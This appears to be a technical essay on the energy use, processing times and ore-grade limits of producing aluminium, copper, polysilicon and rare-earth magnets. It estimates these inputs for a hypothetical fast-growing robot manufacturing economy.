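American refineries used 7.27 kWh on these steps for each kilogram of aluminium in 2003. The theoretical minimum is 0.13 kWh, because the third step reverses the chemistry of the first and only the drying has to require energy. The factor of two in the table above therefore applies only to smelting. From bauxite to metal, the American industry used 23.8 kWh per kilogram on site. Adding the 4 kWh of energy in the carbon brings the total to three times the theoretical minimum for the whole process. Better use of waste heat could save some of this, though the alumina industry's target was a cut of only 25% by 2020.

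Alumina melts above 2,000 °C, which is impractically hot for a smelter. In a Hall-Héroult cell, usually called a pot, it dissolves at 950–980 °C in molten cryolite, a fluoride salt. A current passes from blocks of carbon, the anodes, down through this bath to the carbon lining of the pot. It frees the aluminium, and the oxygen combines with the anodes:

2Al₂O₃ + 3C → 4Al + 3CO₂

Molten aluminium is denser than the bath, so it sinks to the bottom, where a siphon typically removes it once a day (*Embedding Reservoirs in Industrial Models to Exploit their Flexibility*, 2021). Producing a tonne of aluminium uses up about 450 kilograms of carbon from the anodes but only about 19 kilograms of bath material.

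Each aluminium atom needs a fixed number of electrons, so a kilogram takes at least 2,980 ampere-hours. Modern pots waste only about 5% of their current, so any large saving has to come from lowering the voltage. The burning carbon supplies some of the energy, which reduces the theoretical minimum from 9.03 to 5.99 kWh of electricity per kilogram. About 1.7 volts would drive that reaction, but a pot that uses 13 kWh per kilogram runs at a little over 4 volts. Much of the excess turns into the heat that keeps the bath molten. The first commercial pots used more than 40 kWh per kilogram, those of 1948 about 19, and good ones in 1999 about 13.

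The usual figure of about 15 MWh per tonne of aluminium describes an average smelter. Published figures vary partly because they define energy use differently. The International Aluminium Institute's *Primary Aluminium Smelting Energy Intensity* distinguishes the direct current that enters the pots from the smelter's total grid power, which also covers conversion losses and pollution control. *The Potential Role of a Hydrogen Network in Europe* (2022) assumes 15.4 MWh per tonne for the whole route from bauxite if every step runs on electricity. That assumption looks optimistic, because it would leave only about 2.4 MWh for refining the alumina, a third of what American refineries used.

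A smelter also needs a carbon plant to make its anodes. The plant mixes petroleum coke, a by-product of oil refining, with pitch from coal tar or petroleum, presses the mixture into blocks that can weigh over a tonne, and bakes them at up to 1,250 °C. Around 70% of the world's purified petroleum coke goes to aluminium. A closed loop would have to refine oil for its anodes or make the carbon from something else. Anodes that don't burn away would remove this dependence, and the hydrogen study cites an estimate that they could be on sale by 2030. But they would raise the minimum electricity back to 9.03 kWh per kilogram, because carbon would no longer supply part of the energy.

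The largest input to aluminium smelting is a steady supply of electricity. A typical row of 288 pots in 1999 could make about 260,000 tonnes of aluminium a year, enough for 12 million humanoid robots, and drew nearly 400 megawatts day and night. When electricity prices in the American West rose sharply in 2001, smelters in the Pacific Northwest were intact and had ore available, but found it more profitable to stop and sell their power back. About 43% of US smelting capacity shut down, and US output fell from 3.7 to 2.6 million tonnes in one year.

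### Copper

At an ore grade of 0.5%, a tonne of copper takes 200 tonnes of rock. Crushers and rotating mills break the rock into grains about a tenth of a millimetre across, which separates most copper minerals from the worthless ones. The grains go into tanks of water with chemicals that make the copper minerals repel water. These minerals stick to rising air bubbles and float to the top, where paddles skim off the foam. This step, called flotation, turns the 200 tonnes of rock into a little over 3 tonnes of concentrate. Nearly all the rest becomes wet waste that the mine has to store behind a dam.

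The commonest copper mineral, chalcopyrite, contains copper, iron and sulphur. A smelter melts the concentrate at about 1,200 °C in air with extra oxygen, which burns away much of the sulphur and turns the iron into an oxide:

2CuFeS₂ + 4O₂ → Cu₂S + 2FeO + 3SO₂

The iron oxide combines with added sand to form slag, which floats on the molten copper sulphide. Workers pour off the slag, and a converter blows air through the sulphide:

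Cu₂S + O₂ → 2Cu + SO₂

The burning sulphur supplies much of the heat. It also produces sulphur dioxide, a poisonous gas that the smelter usually turns into sulphuric acid, making up to three tonnes of acid for every tonne of copper. Some mines use the acid to dissolve other ores, but a smelter with no customer nearby has to neutralise it.

The metal is now about 99% copper, which is not pure enough for good wire. In electrorefining, plates of this copper hang in an acid bath opposite thin metal sheets. A current dissolves copper from the plates and deposits it on the sheets at a purity of 99.99%, while gold, silver and other impurities sink to the bottom or stay in the liquid. Because the copper starts and finishes as metal, refining takes only about 0.3 kWh per kilogram.

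The whole route to copper takes about 10 kWh per kilogram, less than half as much as aluminium. Copper is also a small industry by weight. *The Energy Required to Produce Materials* (Gutowski, Sahni and colleagues, 2013) doesn't include it among the five materials that dominate the energy used in making materials worldwide, which are steel, cement, paper, plastics and aluminium. The difficulty with copper is the amount of rock that has to be handled.

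### How long the material spends in the plant

The steps above are short compared with the 16 years that an average mine takes to open.

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Ore sinking through a blast furnace | 6–8 hours |
| Oxygen converter or electric arc furnace | Under an hour |
| Cooling cast steel enough to handle | Most of a day |
| Alumina turning into aluminium in a pot | About a day |
| Electrorefining copper | About a week |
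| Baking a carbon anode | Several weeks |

Electrorefining is slow because a stronger current would make the copper grow in branches, which trap impurities and can cause short circuits. Baking carbon anodes for aluminium smelting is slow because they have to heat up gradually while gases escape from the pitch. In both cases, a plant can produce more by adding tanks or ovens. A refinery with a thousand tanks delivers copper every day, even though each sheet spends a week in the bath.

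Transport often takes longer than processing. Bauxite from Guinea, for example, spends more than a month at sea on its way to Chinese refineries. A builder who put the mine, refinery and smelter side by side could avoid most of this delay, though ore deposits and cheap electricity are often far apart.

These times matter little even to a fast-growing loop. If the loop doubles every year, it grows by 1.3% in the week that copper spends in the refining tanks and by about 6% in a month. The chemistry of metals therefore explains almost none of a lead time of a decade or more. Building the smelter takes much longer (see "Why refineries take years to build and to reach full output").

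### Ore grade and Skinner's barrier

Halving the ore grade doubles the rock a mine has to dig and grind for each tonne of metal. A tonne of copper takes 200 tonnes of rock at a grade of 0.5% and 400 tonnes at 0.25%, which requires about twice as many trucks and mills. Smelting costs stay the same, because flotation produces the same concentrate from either ore. *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore assumes that the cost of mining and milling rises in inverse proportion to the grade.

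The results it cites fall on either side of inverse proportion between energy and ore grade. Fizaine and Court compared 34 metals and found that the energy for the entire route rises more slowly, in proportion to the grade to the power of −0.6, so halving the grade adds only about 50%. Koppelaar and Koppelaar looked at mining and milling alone and found a steeper rise, because poor ores often need finer grinding as well.

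Copper ore grades have fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. In Chilean mines they fell by a quarter between 2003 and 2013, while energy use rose by 46%, partly because the mines were producing more. The study estimates how much further grades would fall if copper use grew in step with the economy.

| Size of economy | Poorest ore worth mining | Mining equipment per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
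| Today | about 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | about 1.35 times |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2 times |
| 10 times | about 0.15% | about 3.3 times |

In the study's model, if mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed ten times as much equipment, the economy's maximum growth rate would fall only from 0.788 to 0.770 a year, lengthening the doubling time by about a week. This calculation again accounts for the extra equipment needed to mine poor ore, but not for the wait for new mines.

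The last row of the table is the least reliable, because an economy of that size would need about 7.2 billion tonnes of copper beyond what miners have already extracted. That is more than the study's estimate of all the copper left in the ground. The economy would have to use less copper per unit of output or mine rock that nobody now counts as a resource.

Ordinary rock may take far more energy to process than ore. The geologist Brian Skinner argued in 1976 that scarce metals, including copper, nickel, zinc and gold, occur in two distinct forms with little in between. In ores, they form their own mineral grains, which a mill can free and flotation can collect. In ordinary rock, single atoms of the metal replace other atoms inside common silicate minerals. Grinding can't separate these atoms, so a plant would have to break down the whole rock chemically, using an estimated 100 to 1,000 times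 as much energy as it would for ore. Skinner called the boundary between the two forms the mineralogical barrier. For copper, it probably lies near a grade of 0.1%, and conventional flotation becomes impractical below about 0.2%.

The barrier would not stop robots from being built. Even if producing copper took a hundred times as much energy as it does today, the 6 kilograms in one humanoid would take about 6,000 kWh, less than the robot uses in a year if it draws 1 kilowatt. The copper in power lines, motors and solar plants would take much more energy to produce.

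Iron and aluminium have no such barrier, because they are among the most abundant elements in the Earth's crust. Workable iron ores contain 30–65% iron, so even at ten times today's extraction, the equipment needed per tonne would rise by a factor of at most 1.4. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the crust, and clays could replace bauxite at a higher cost.

### Aluminium in place of copper

Aluminium has 61% of copper's conductivity, so an aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current. The wire still weighs only half as much because aluminium is less than a third as dense as copper. Most overhead power lines use aluminium for this reason. Producing half a kilogram of aluminium also takes roughly as much energy as producing the kilogram of copper it replaces, at about 12 kWh compared with 10 kWh.

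According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, motors and transformers with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large and heavy as copper-wound ones with the same output. This hardly matters for a transformer in a yard or a pump bolted to a floor, but it matters more in a robot's arm, where the shoulder has to lift the elbow motor. Robots would therefore be among the last machines to switch from copper to aluminium. They contain so little copper that a loop could reserve its supply for them and use aluminium almost everywhere else.

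Switching from copper to aluminium could also avoid some of the delays in opening copper mines. Many bauxite deposits are soft and close to the surface, so miners can dig them without drilling or blasting. But the builder would need more alumina refineries and smelters, and much more electricity.

### The energy in one robot and its factories

A 70-kilogram humanoid contains roughly 21 kilograms of aluminium, 6 of copper and perhaps 25 of steel. The metal in its share of the factories, mines and power plants that support it is harder to estimate. The example below assumes 5 tonnes of metal per robot, nearly all of it steel.

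| Metal | kWh per kg | In the robot (kg) | Energy (kWh) | In the plant (kg) | Energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 6.6 | 25 | 170 | 4,500 | 29,800 |
| Aluminium | 23.8 | 21 | 500 | 300 | 7,100 |
| Copper | 10.3 | 6 | 60 | 200 | 2,100 |
| Total | | 52 | 730 | 5,000 | 39,000 |

The metal in the robot takes about 730 kWh to produce, as much as the robot uses in a month at 1 kilowatt. At ten cents per kWh, this costs $73. Aluminium accounts for two-thirds of the energy, so the total depends mostly on the figure used for aluminium. With the hydrogen study's 15.4 kWh per kilogram, the total falls to about 550 kWh. With the U.S. Department of Energy's broadest figure of 45.2 kWh per kilogram, which includes the fuel burned in power stations and the energy in the anodes, it rises to about 1,200 kWh.

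Making the metal for the plant takes over fifty times as much energy as making the metal for the robot. Each additional tonne of plant adds about 8,000 kWh, so readers who think 5 tonnes is too low or too high can scale the result. In a loop that doubles every year, making the metal for new robots and their plant takes an average of 4.5 kilowatts for each robot in service at the start of the year, on top of the 1 kilowatt each robot uses to work.

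If solar panels supplied all of this energy, with the same output and copper content as in the earlier estimate for powering a robot, each robot would need about 23 kilowatts of panels for metal production, plus the 5 kilowatts to power itself. Together, these panels would contain about 150 kilograms of copper, most of the 200 kilograms in the example. The example leaves out the energy needed to make the factories' concrete and the panels' silicon.

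## Purifying silicon and separating rare earths

Purifying silicon and rare earths is harder than obtaining their ores. A chip maker needs silicon with less than one foreign atom in a billion, and a magnet maker needs neodymium separated from most of the other rare earths in its ore. The raw materials are plentiful. Silicon makes up over a quarter of the Earth's crust by weight, mostly in ordinary sand and rock, and rare earths are more common than their name suggests. The IEA's *Rare earth elements* (2026) puts world reserves at over 90 million tonnes of oxide, enough for about 400 years at the present rate of use.

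Most of silicon's impurities, such as iron and phosphorus, behave very differently from silicon, so a plant can remove almost all of them by turning the silicon into a liquid compound and distilling it. The main impurities in a rare earth are other rare earths, which are so similar that separating them to even 99.5% purity takes a long chain of tanks.

### From quartz to polysilicon

Silicon production starts with quartz, a form of silicon dioxide that is usually over 99% pure when it leaves the quarry. An electric arc furnace heats the quartz with coal, coke, charcoal or woodchips:

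SiO₂ + 2C → Si + 2CO

In the hottest part of the furnace, at about 2,000 °C, quartz reacts with silicon to form silicon monoxide gas. Some of the gas reacts with silicon carbide to form liquid silicon. The rest rises into a cooler zone, where it reacts with carbon to form more silicon carbide, which sinks back into the hottest part. Any gas that gets past the carbon burns to silica dust at the top, so the choice of carbon greatly affects how much silicon the furnace yields.

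*Pilot-Scale Silicon Production Using SiC as Reduction Material* (Voldsund, Wegge and colleagues, 2026) notes that this process has hardly changed in a hundred years and puts its theoretical energy use at 8.4 kWh per kilogram of silicon. Actual furnaces use 11–13 kWh, according to *Electrowinning of Silicon using SiO2* (Jahrsengene and Osen, 2026). The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) calculates that a 35-megawatt furnace takes in 7.5 tonnes of quartz and 2.8 tonnes of carbon an hour and produces just over 3 tonnes of silicon.

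A closed loop without coal mines could use charcoal instead. It could also split the quartz with electricity, as smelters do with alumina, but Jahrsengene and Osen expect this to take more energy than the arc furnace. With anodes that give off oxygen, the minimum is 9.55 kWh per kilogram of silicon, and a working cell would probably need 14 kWh or more. The method has not gone beyond pilot scale.

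Silicon from the arc furnace is about 98% pure, which is enough for aluminium alloys but not for electronics. A few atoms of boron or phosphorus per million change how well silicon conducts, and metals such as iron trap the charges that light frees in a solar cell. Most producers purify the silicon by the Siemens process, which turns it into polysilicon, the very pure starting material for solar cells and chips.

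1. Hydrogen chloride gas reacts with powdered silicon at about 300 °C: Si + 3HCl → SiHCl₃ + H₂. The main product, trichlorosilane, is a liquid that boils at 32 °C.
2. Tall columns distil the liquid. Silicon tetrachloride, a by-product, boils at 57 °C, boron trichloride at about 13 °C and phosphorus trichloride at about 76 °C, so they all separate from it. Metal chlorides mostly stay at the bottom.
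3. Trichlorosilane vapour and hydrogen flow past thin silicon rods, which an electric current heats to about 1,100 °C. Pure silicon settles on the rods: SiHCl₃ + H₂ → Si + 3HCl.
4. Workers or machines break up the finished rods and etch the pieces with acid or alkali to clean the surface. The plant collects the hydrogen and hydrogen chloride and uses them again.

Polysilicon then has to become a single crystal. In the Czochralski method, a machine melts it in a silica crucible, dips a small seed crystal into the melt and slowly pulls the seed up as silicon freezes onto it. Many of the remaining impurities stay in the liquid. The crucible slowly dissolves into the melt, so it must be very pure. Its makers use quartz from a few unusually pure deposits, such as Spruce Pine in North Carolina.

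The table combines the arc furnace figures with figures from *Analysis of the Electricity Consumption for the Production of Electronic-Grade Polysilicon* (Brailovsky, Gervais and Nold, 2025) and the 2024 average for crystal pulling in China from TaiyangNews' *China Updates Solar PV Energy Consumption & Efficiency Standards*.

| Step | Solar cells (kWh per kg) | Chips (kWh per kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Arc furnace | 11–13 | 11–13 |
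| Making trichlorosilane | 9 | 9 |
| Distillation | waste heat (3 rounds) | waste heat (5 rounds) |
| Deposition on rods | 35–45 | 66 |
| Gas recovery, hydrogen, etching, other | 16 | 17 |
| Crystal growth | 22 | 22 or more |
| Total | 93–105 | 125 or more |

Deposition takes more energy for chips mainly because the rods grow more slowly, so the reactor has to stay hot for longer. Solar rods can thicken by 1.9 millimetres an hour, but chip makers want a smooth, even rod, which limits growth to about 1 millimetre an hour. If these rates refer to the diameter, growing a rod from 2 centimetres to 15–18 takes about three days for solar cells and six for chips.

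The chip column is less certain than the solar one. Brailovsky and colleagues also used company reports to estimate that chip-grade polysilicon alone takes 102–124 kWh of electricity per kilogram, compared with 92 in the table. The most demanding grades may need 200. The study, commissioned by the German polysilicon maker Wacker, publishes too little data for outsiders to check the higher figures. The difference is trivial for a robot, since a few grams of chip silicon take about 1 kWh at most.

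### How pure silicon has to be

Orrell, Arnquist and colleagues (2017), in *Naturally occurring 32Si and low-background silicon dark matter detectors*, list the usual grades.

| Grade | Purity |
|---|---|
| From the arc furnace | about 98% |
| Solar | 99.9999–99.99999% |
| Chips | over 99.9999999% |
| Siemens process at its best | 99.999999999% |

Buyers of solar silicon now ask for higher purity than this. Brailovsky and colleagues give specifications that limit solar polysilicon to 2.5 × 10¹⁴ atoms of phosphorus and similar elements per cubic centimetre. Silicon has about 5 × 10²² atoms in that volume, so the limit is five atoms in a billion. The strictest chip grade allows three in a hundred billion.

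Solar cells can work with silicon much less pure than ordinary polysilicon. *Production of Upgraded Metallurgical Grade (UMG) silicon* (Míguez Novoa, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a Spanish process that does not use trichlorosilane. Molten slag draws boron out of the liquid silicon, a vacuum evaporates the phosphorus, and slow freezing from one end pushes the metals into the last part to solidify. The product still contains 0.1–0.3 parts per million of phosphorus by weight, roughly 20 to 50 times the limit for solar polysilicon. Yet nearly 100,000 cells made from it on a commercial production line had an average efficiency of 18.40%, compared with 18.49% for ordinary polysilicon cells in the same batch.

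Those cells were of an older design that wastes more of the light, so they had less efficiency to lose to impurities. The best cell of a newer design reached 20.1% efficiency after an extra phosphorus treatment drew metals out of the wafers. For the still more efficient cells that now dominate the market, the team tested only some of the manufacturing steps. Several team members work for the companies that developed the process. Those companies planned a factory in Puertollano but stopped because of the market, after Siemens producers had expanded and cut their costs. A closed loop could accept slightly worse panels in return for a simpler plant, so a process that failed commercially might still suit it.

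Conventional plants are improving too. According to OPIS's *China Tightens Energy Standards for Polysilicon, Wafers*, the Chinese producer Tongwei used 46 kWh of electricity per kilogram of polysilicon in 2024, while its competitor GCL used only 13.8 kWh for granular polysilicon, which grows on pebbles floating in hot gas. GCL's figure probably leaves out a good deal of steam and other heat. InfoLink, a market research firm, puts total energy use at granular plants at 3.7–4.2 kilograms of coal equivalent (30–34 kWh) per kilogram.

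Turning quartz into silicon crystal takes about 90 kWh per kilogram, nearly four times as much energy as making aluminium. But a solar panel uses only about 2 kilograms of polysilicon per kilowatt of rated power, which takes about 180 kWh to make. Averaging a fifth of its rated power, the panel produces that much in 38 days. The 28 kilowatts of panels per robot in the earlier example would contain 56 kilograms of silicon. Making it would add about 5,000 kWh, or about an eighth, to the 39,000 kWh needed for the metal in each robot's share of the plant. Each step in making the silicon takes a few days. Silicon is also easy to buy, since Chinese polysilicon plants ran at about a third of their capacity in the first half of 2026.

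### From rare-earth ore to a mixed solution

Most rare earths come from two minerals, bastnäsite and monazite. McNulty, Hazen and Park (2022), in *Processing the ores of rare-earth elements*, give grades of 2–10% for the big hard-rock deposits, at least four times the average copper grade. Crushing, flotation and magnets turn the ore into a concentrate that is 50–60% rare earths. Only 50–80% of the rare earths in the ore end up in the final compounds.

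The minerals resist ordinary acids, so the next step is to break them down, which the industry calls cracking. A kiln bakes the concentrate with strong sulphuric acid at 200–600 °C. With RE standing for any rare earth, the reaction for monazite is roughly:

2REPO₄ + 3H₂SO₄ → RE₂(SO₄)₃ + 2H₃PO₄

Water then dissolves the rare-earth sulphates. Bastnäsite contains fluorine, which leaves the kiln as hydrogen fluoride, a poisonous gas that the plant has to capture. Some plants crack monazite with hot caustic soda instead. After leaching, the solution contains all the rare earths in the ore, along with iron, aluminium, thorium and uranium.

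Thorium is a radioactive metal that occurs in all rare-earth ores, and monazite contains the most. Indian beach monazite contains 57.5% rare-earth oxides and 8% thorium oxide, so every tonne of rare-earth oxide comes with about 140 kilograms of thorium oxide. If neodymium and praseodymium make up about a fifth of the rare earths in the monazite, making the magnets for one humanoid would leave almost a kilogram of thorium oxide. McNulty and colleagues report that no plant can yet remove the thorium before cracking. Plants remove it from the solution afterwards by precipitation or extra extraction steps, and someone then has to store it. The main danger is inhaled dust. In the United States, mines that dig beach sand for other minerals blend the monazite with waste sand and bury it.

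McNulty and colleagues also cite an estimate of 2,000 tonnes of solid waste per tonne of rare earths. This can't be typical of hard-rock mines, because at average recovery about 30 tonnes of 5% ore yield a tonne of rare earths. The estimate fits much poorer deposits, such as the clays of southern China and Myanmar, in which rare-earth ions cling loosely to the grains. A weak salt solution washes the ions off without crushing or cracking, and the clays contain little thorium. Many operators pump the solution straight into the hillside, where it can pollute soil and groundwater.

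### Why neighbouring rare earths are hard to separate

Fifteen of the 17 rare earths are consecutive in the periodic table, from lanthanum to lutetium. Each has one more proton and one more electron than the one before. The extra electron goes into an inner shell, while chemistry depends mostly on the outer electrons, which stay the same. In water, nearly all of them form ions with a charge of three. The only useful difference between these ions is size. The added proton pulls the electrons in slightly, so each ion is about 1% smaller than the one before.

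Early chemists separated rare earths using tiny differences in how readily their salts crystallise. In 1907 Georges Urbain isolated lutetium from ytterbium with 15,000 crystallisations in a row. Since the 1960s, industry has used solvent extraction, which separates dissolved metals by passing them repeatedly between a watery and an oily liquid. Innovate UK Business Connect (2025) gives solvent extraction the top rating for technological maturity.

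The oily liquid is mostly kerosene. Between 3% and 10% of it is an extractant, usually an acid called P507, which takes up a rare-earth ion and releases three hydrogen ions into the water. Writing the extractant as HA:

RE³⁺ + 3HA ⇌ REA₃ + 3H⁺

A paddle stirs the two liquids together in a tank. They then flow into a second tank and separate, with the kerosene on top. P507 holds the heavier element's smaller ions a little more firmly, so the kerosene ends up with slightly more of that element. Adding acid reverses the reaction and returns metal to the water.

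The separation factor, β, measures how well one such stage separates two elements. It is the ratio of the two elements in the kerosene divided by their ratio in the water, so a β of 1 means no separation. For neodymium and praseodymium with P507, β is about 1.5. Suppose the water starts with 100 grams of each, and half the praseodymium moves into the kerosene. Then 60 grams of neodymium move with it, leaving 40 grams of neodymium and 50 of praseodymium in the water. The neodymium in the kerosene is now 55% pure.

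Rare earths that are further apart in the periodic table are much easier to separate. *Environmentally friendly comprehensive hydrometallurgical method development for neodymium recovery* reports laboratory tests in which four stages removed over 99.9% of the dysprosium and terbium from a solution that also contained neodymium. About 27% of the neodymium was removed with them, so even this easy separation needs some washing afterwards.

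### The minimum number of stages

A plant connects many stages in a row, and the kerosene and water flow through them in opposite directions. Each stage multiplies the ratio of the two elements by β, so N stages multiply it by β^N.

Suppose both products should be 99.9% pure. At one end of the row, element A must outnumber element B by 0.999 to 0.001, or 999 to 1. At the other end, B must outnumber A by as much. Between the two ends, the ratio changes by a factor of 999 × 999, or about a million. The minimum number of stages is therefore:

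N = ln[(0.999/0.001)²] / ln β = 13.8 / ln β

With a β of 1.5 this gives 34 stages, and with 2.5 it gives 15. The same formula works for other purities.

| β | Stages for 99% | Stages for 99.9% | Stages for 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 23 | 34 | 45 |
| 2 | 13 | 20 | 27 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 5.8 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

At a β of 1.5, cutting the impurities to a tenth takes only 11 more stages. A slightly better extractant makes a bigger difference, because raising β from 1.5 to 2 removes 14 of the 34 stages. *Predictive capability evaluation and mechanism of Ce (III) extraction using solvent extraction* measured the β of 5.8 in the table for cerium and neodymium, and judged it too low for a feasible separation. It is too low for a single stage, but eight ideal stages would be enough.

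McNulty and colleagues report that a complete rare-earth plant may have well over 1,500 stages, far more than the formula gives. The formula covers only one pair of elements, and separating fifteen rare earths takes fourteen splits. At 34 stages each, that makes 476, though many real splits are easier and need fewer. The plant's total also includes stages that wash impurities out of the kerosene and stages that strip the finished product from it. Plants need still more stages because mixing is never perfect and droplets of one liquid get carried along in the other.

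The formula's minimum of 34 stages also applies only to a plant that delivers nothing. Each end of the row has to send metal back towards the middle to keep the ratio climbing, and 34 stages are enough only if all of the metal goes back. The minimum return flow can be calculated with the standard equation for distillation columns, because the same mathematics applies. For an equal mixture with a β of 1.5, it is 4 kilograms of metal for every kilogram of the more extractable product, but at exactly that flow the row would have to be infinitely long. Designers choose a return flow between the minimum and all of the metal, which usually means both more than 34 stages and a large circulating flow.

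### The metal inside the tanks

The plant cannot deliver a pure product until all this circulating metal is in the tanks. In a row of 100 stages that separates an equal mixture, the two liquids together carry about 10 kilograms of metal through each stage per hour for every kilogram of neodymium that leaves per hour. If each stage holds half an hour's flow of both liquids, it contains about 5 kilograms of metal and the whole row about 500, which is three weeks' output of neodymium. A plant that separates many elements has several such rows, and each one feeds the next.

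When a plant starts up or its operators change a setting, the effect spreads from tank to tank, and the composition at the ends settles only after the plant has replaced its contents, probably more than once. By this estimate, settling takes weeks for one row and could take months for a whole plant. An error in the acid supply can spoil the product for just as long. In *Rare Earth Element SX Systems*, Koermer and Noble (2020) note that long retention times and recirculating loops make such plants hard to model. They looked for an objective criterion for when a test plant has settled, because judging by eye is subjective and can distort comparisons of the plant's performance.

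Slow settling also makes experiments slow. An operator who tries a new setting may wait weeks for the result, which limits how quickly anyone, human or AI, can learn by trial and error. Simulation helps, but it needs measurements of how each element divides between the liquids in every mixture the plant will encounter. The IEA lists these measurements among the main gaps in knowledge outside China. ("Why refineries take years to build and to reach full output" returns to the effect on new plants.)

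The stock of metal is a smaller burden for a loop that already has a working plant, because the loop can fill each tank in a new row with solution from the matching tank in the old one. The new row then starts close to its final state. If plants hold a month's output and the loop doubles every year, filling new tanks uses about 6% of production.

A loop that needs rare earths only for magnets can also skip most of the separations. Neodymium and praseodymium do almost the same job in a magnet, so manufacturers often buy them as a mixture, which avoids the most difficult common separation. The plant then has to separate the pair from the lighter and heavier rare earths. With P507, β is typically about 2 between cerium and praseodymium, and about 10 between neodymium and samarium, the next element that occurs in nature. The formula gives 20 stages for the first cut and 6 for the second, compared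 with hundreds for a full separation. Roasting can also give cerium a charge of four, which makes it much easier to remove.

### From oxide to magnet

Acid strips the purified rare earth from the kerosene, and oxalic acid turns it into a solid. Heating this to about 900 °C leaves an oxide. Magnets need the metal, so the oxide goes into a cell that resembles a small aluminium pot, with molten fluoride salt at over 1,000 °C and carbon anodes:

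2Nd₂O₃ + 3C → 4Nd + 3CO₂

Calcium can also remove the oxygen, and producers often use it for the heavier rare earths. The resulting metal is usually 98–99% pure. Rare earths react with almost everything, including the crucible. McNulty and colleagues describe getting oxygen, carbon and similar impurities below 0.1% as very difficult.

An NdFeB magnet consists mostly of tiny crystals of Nd₂Fe₁₄B, which is 27% neodymium by weight. Makers add slightly more neodymium than that because the surplus forms a thin film around each crystal, which keeps the crystal's magnetism from flipping when a neighbouring crystal's does.

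1. A furnace melts the metals together and pours them onto a cold spinning wheel, where they freeze into thin flakes.
2. Mills grind the flakes to a powder a few thousandths of a millimetre across, under inert gas because the powder can catch fire in air.
3. A press compacts the powder in a strong magnetic field, which lines up the crystals.
4. An oven at a little over 1,000 °C fuses the powder into a solid block, a step known as sintering.
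5. Machines cut the block to shape and coat it against rust, and a powerful pulse magnetises it.

Heat lowers a magnet's coercivity, its resistance to demagnetisation. Replacing some of the neodymium with dysprosium or terbium, two heavy rare earths, raises coercivity, and the best grades withstand up to 230 °C. Demagnetisation usually starts at the edges of the magnet's crystals, so manufacturers can coat the finished magnet with dysprosium or terbium and heat it so that the metal diffuses inward along those edges. This method, called grain boundary diffusion, uses much less of the scarce metal. According to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026), patents cover much of the method, and only one company outside China supplies the equipment, reportedly at over ten times the Chinese price.

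### The balance problem

Miners cannot dig up dysprosium by itself, because every ore contains a fixed mixture of rare earths. Mining more of one means mining more of the others, and demand does not match the mixture. The industry calls this the balance problem or the basket problem. Neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium account for 96% of the market's value, according to the IEA. Cerium and lanthanum make up almost half of its volume but very little of its value.

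Ores can contain rare earths in very uneven proportions. In the bastnäsite at Mountain Pass in California, about 83% of the rare earths are cerium and lanthanum, 16% are neodymium and praseodymium, and only about 0.05% are dysprosium and terbium. A humanoid robot with 3.5–4 kilograms of magnets needs about 1.2 kilograms of rare earths. If dysprosium or terbium makes up 2% of the magnets' weight, the robot needs about 75 grams of those two elements.

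| Goal | Rare earths to process per robot | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| Enough neodymium and praseodymium | 7.5 kg | about 6 kg of cerium and lanthanum |
| Enough dysprosium and terbium as well | 150 kg | about 125 kg of cerium and lanthanum, 23 kg of neodymium and praseodymium |

The light rare earths are therefore not much of a burden. The 7.5 kilograms come from about 230 kilograms of ore at a grade of 5%, compared with 1.3 tonnes of ore for the robot's copper. The balance problem hurts a mining company because it has to pay for separating cerium that it can hardly sell. In a closed loop nothing has to be sold, so the problem only means building some additional plant and storing 6 kilograms of harmless oxide per robot.

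However, getting the heavy rare earths dysprosium and terbium from Mountain Pass ore would require an operation twenty times as large. Clay deposits are a much better source. If dysprosium and terbium make up 3% of the rare earths in a clay, producing 75 grams of them requires extracting only 2.5 kilograms of rare earths in total. A loop that uses the best magnets would need both a hard-rock mine and a clay deposit, and good clays are known in far fewer places. Dysprosium and terbium are therefore the magnet ingredients most worth designing out of the robot.

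### Robots with weaker magnets, or none

A robot loses very little performance without dysprosium and terbium, the heavy rare earths in its motor magnets. S&P Global reports, citing the head of MP Materials, the company that runs Mountain Pass, that a major magnet buyer has already dropped heavy rare earths from its specification. Motors without them have to stay cooler. If a motor's temperature limit falls from 150 °C to 100 °C in a room at 25 °C, it can shed only 60% as much heat. But heat grows with the square of torque, the turning force the motor exerts, and cooler copper conducts better, so the torque it can sustain falls by just under a fifth. A fan or a slower pace of work could make up for this, and short bursts of high torque are hardly affected.

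Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths. They are a ceramic of iron oxide with some strontium or barium, and ordinary kilns can fire them. Their energy product, the usual measure of a magnet's strength for its volume, is about a tenth that of NdFeB. This tenfold difference overstates the loss in a motor, because energy product rises with the square of the magnetic field. A ferrite magnet's field is about a third as strong, so a motor of the same design needs about three times the volume for the same torque. Arranging the magnets to concentrate their field in the gap between rotor and stator can reduce this to 1.5 to 2 times.

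If motors make up 15 kilograms of a 70-kilogram humanoid, switching to ferrite magnets would add roughly 8 to 30 kilograms, before counting the stronger joints and larger battery that the extra weight requires. Higher gearing is another option, since a motor with a third of the torque delivers the same power at three times the speed. But the gears add friction and inertia, which make the joint much harder for an outside force to move. This is a serious drawback in a leg that has to catch a stumble, but a minor one in an arm that moves boxes.

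Motors can also work without permanent magnets. Induction motors, which date from the 1880s, use electric current to create the magnetic field, and reluctance motors pull a shaped piece of iron into line with their coils. The IEA estimates that rare-earth motors use 20–40% less energy than ordinary ones, so a robot without them would need 25–67% more energy for its motors. If motors account for most of the robot's 1 kilowatt, it would need up to 1.7 kilowatts and a correspondingly larger battery. Small motors lose the most efficiency, because the coils must magnetise an air gap that doesn't shrink in proportion to the motor. The coils also draw current just to maintain the field while a joint holds still.

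| Motor | Rare earths per robot | Cost to a 70-kilogram humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| NdFeB with dysprosium or terbium | about 1.2 kg | None |
| NdFeB without them | about 1.2 kg, all light | Almost a fifth less sustained torque, or better cooling |
| Ferrite | None | 8–30 kg more weight, or higher gearing |
| No magnets | None | 25–67% more energy for the motors, and more weight |

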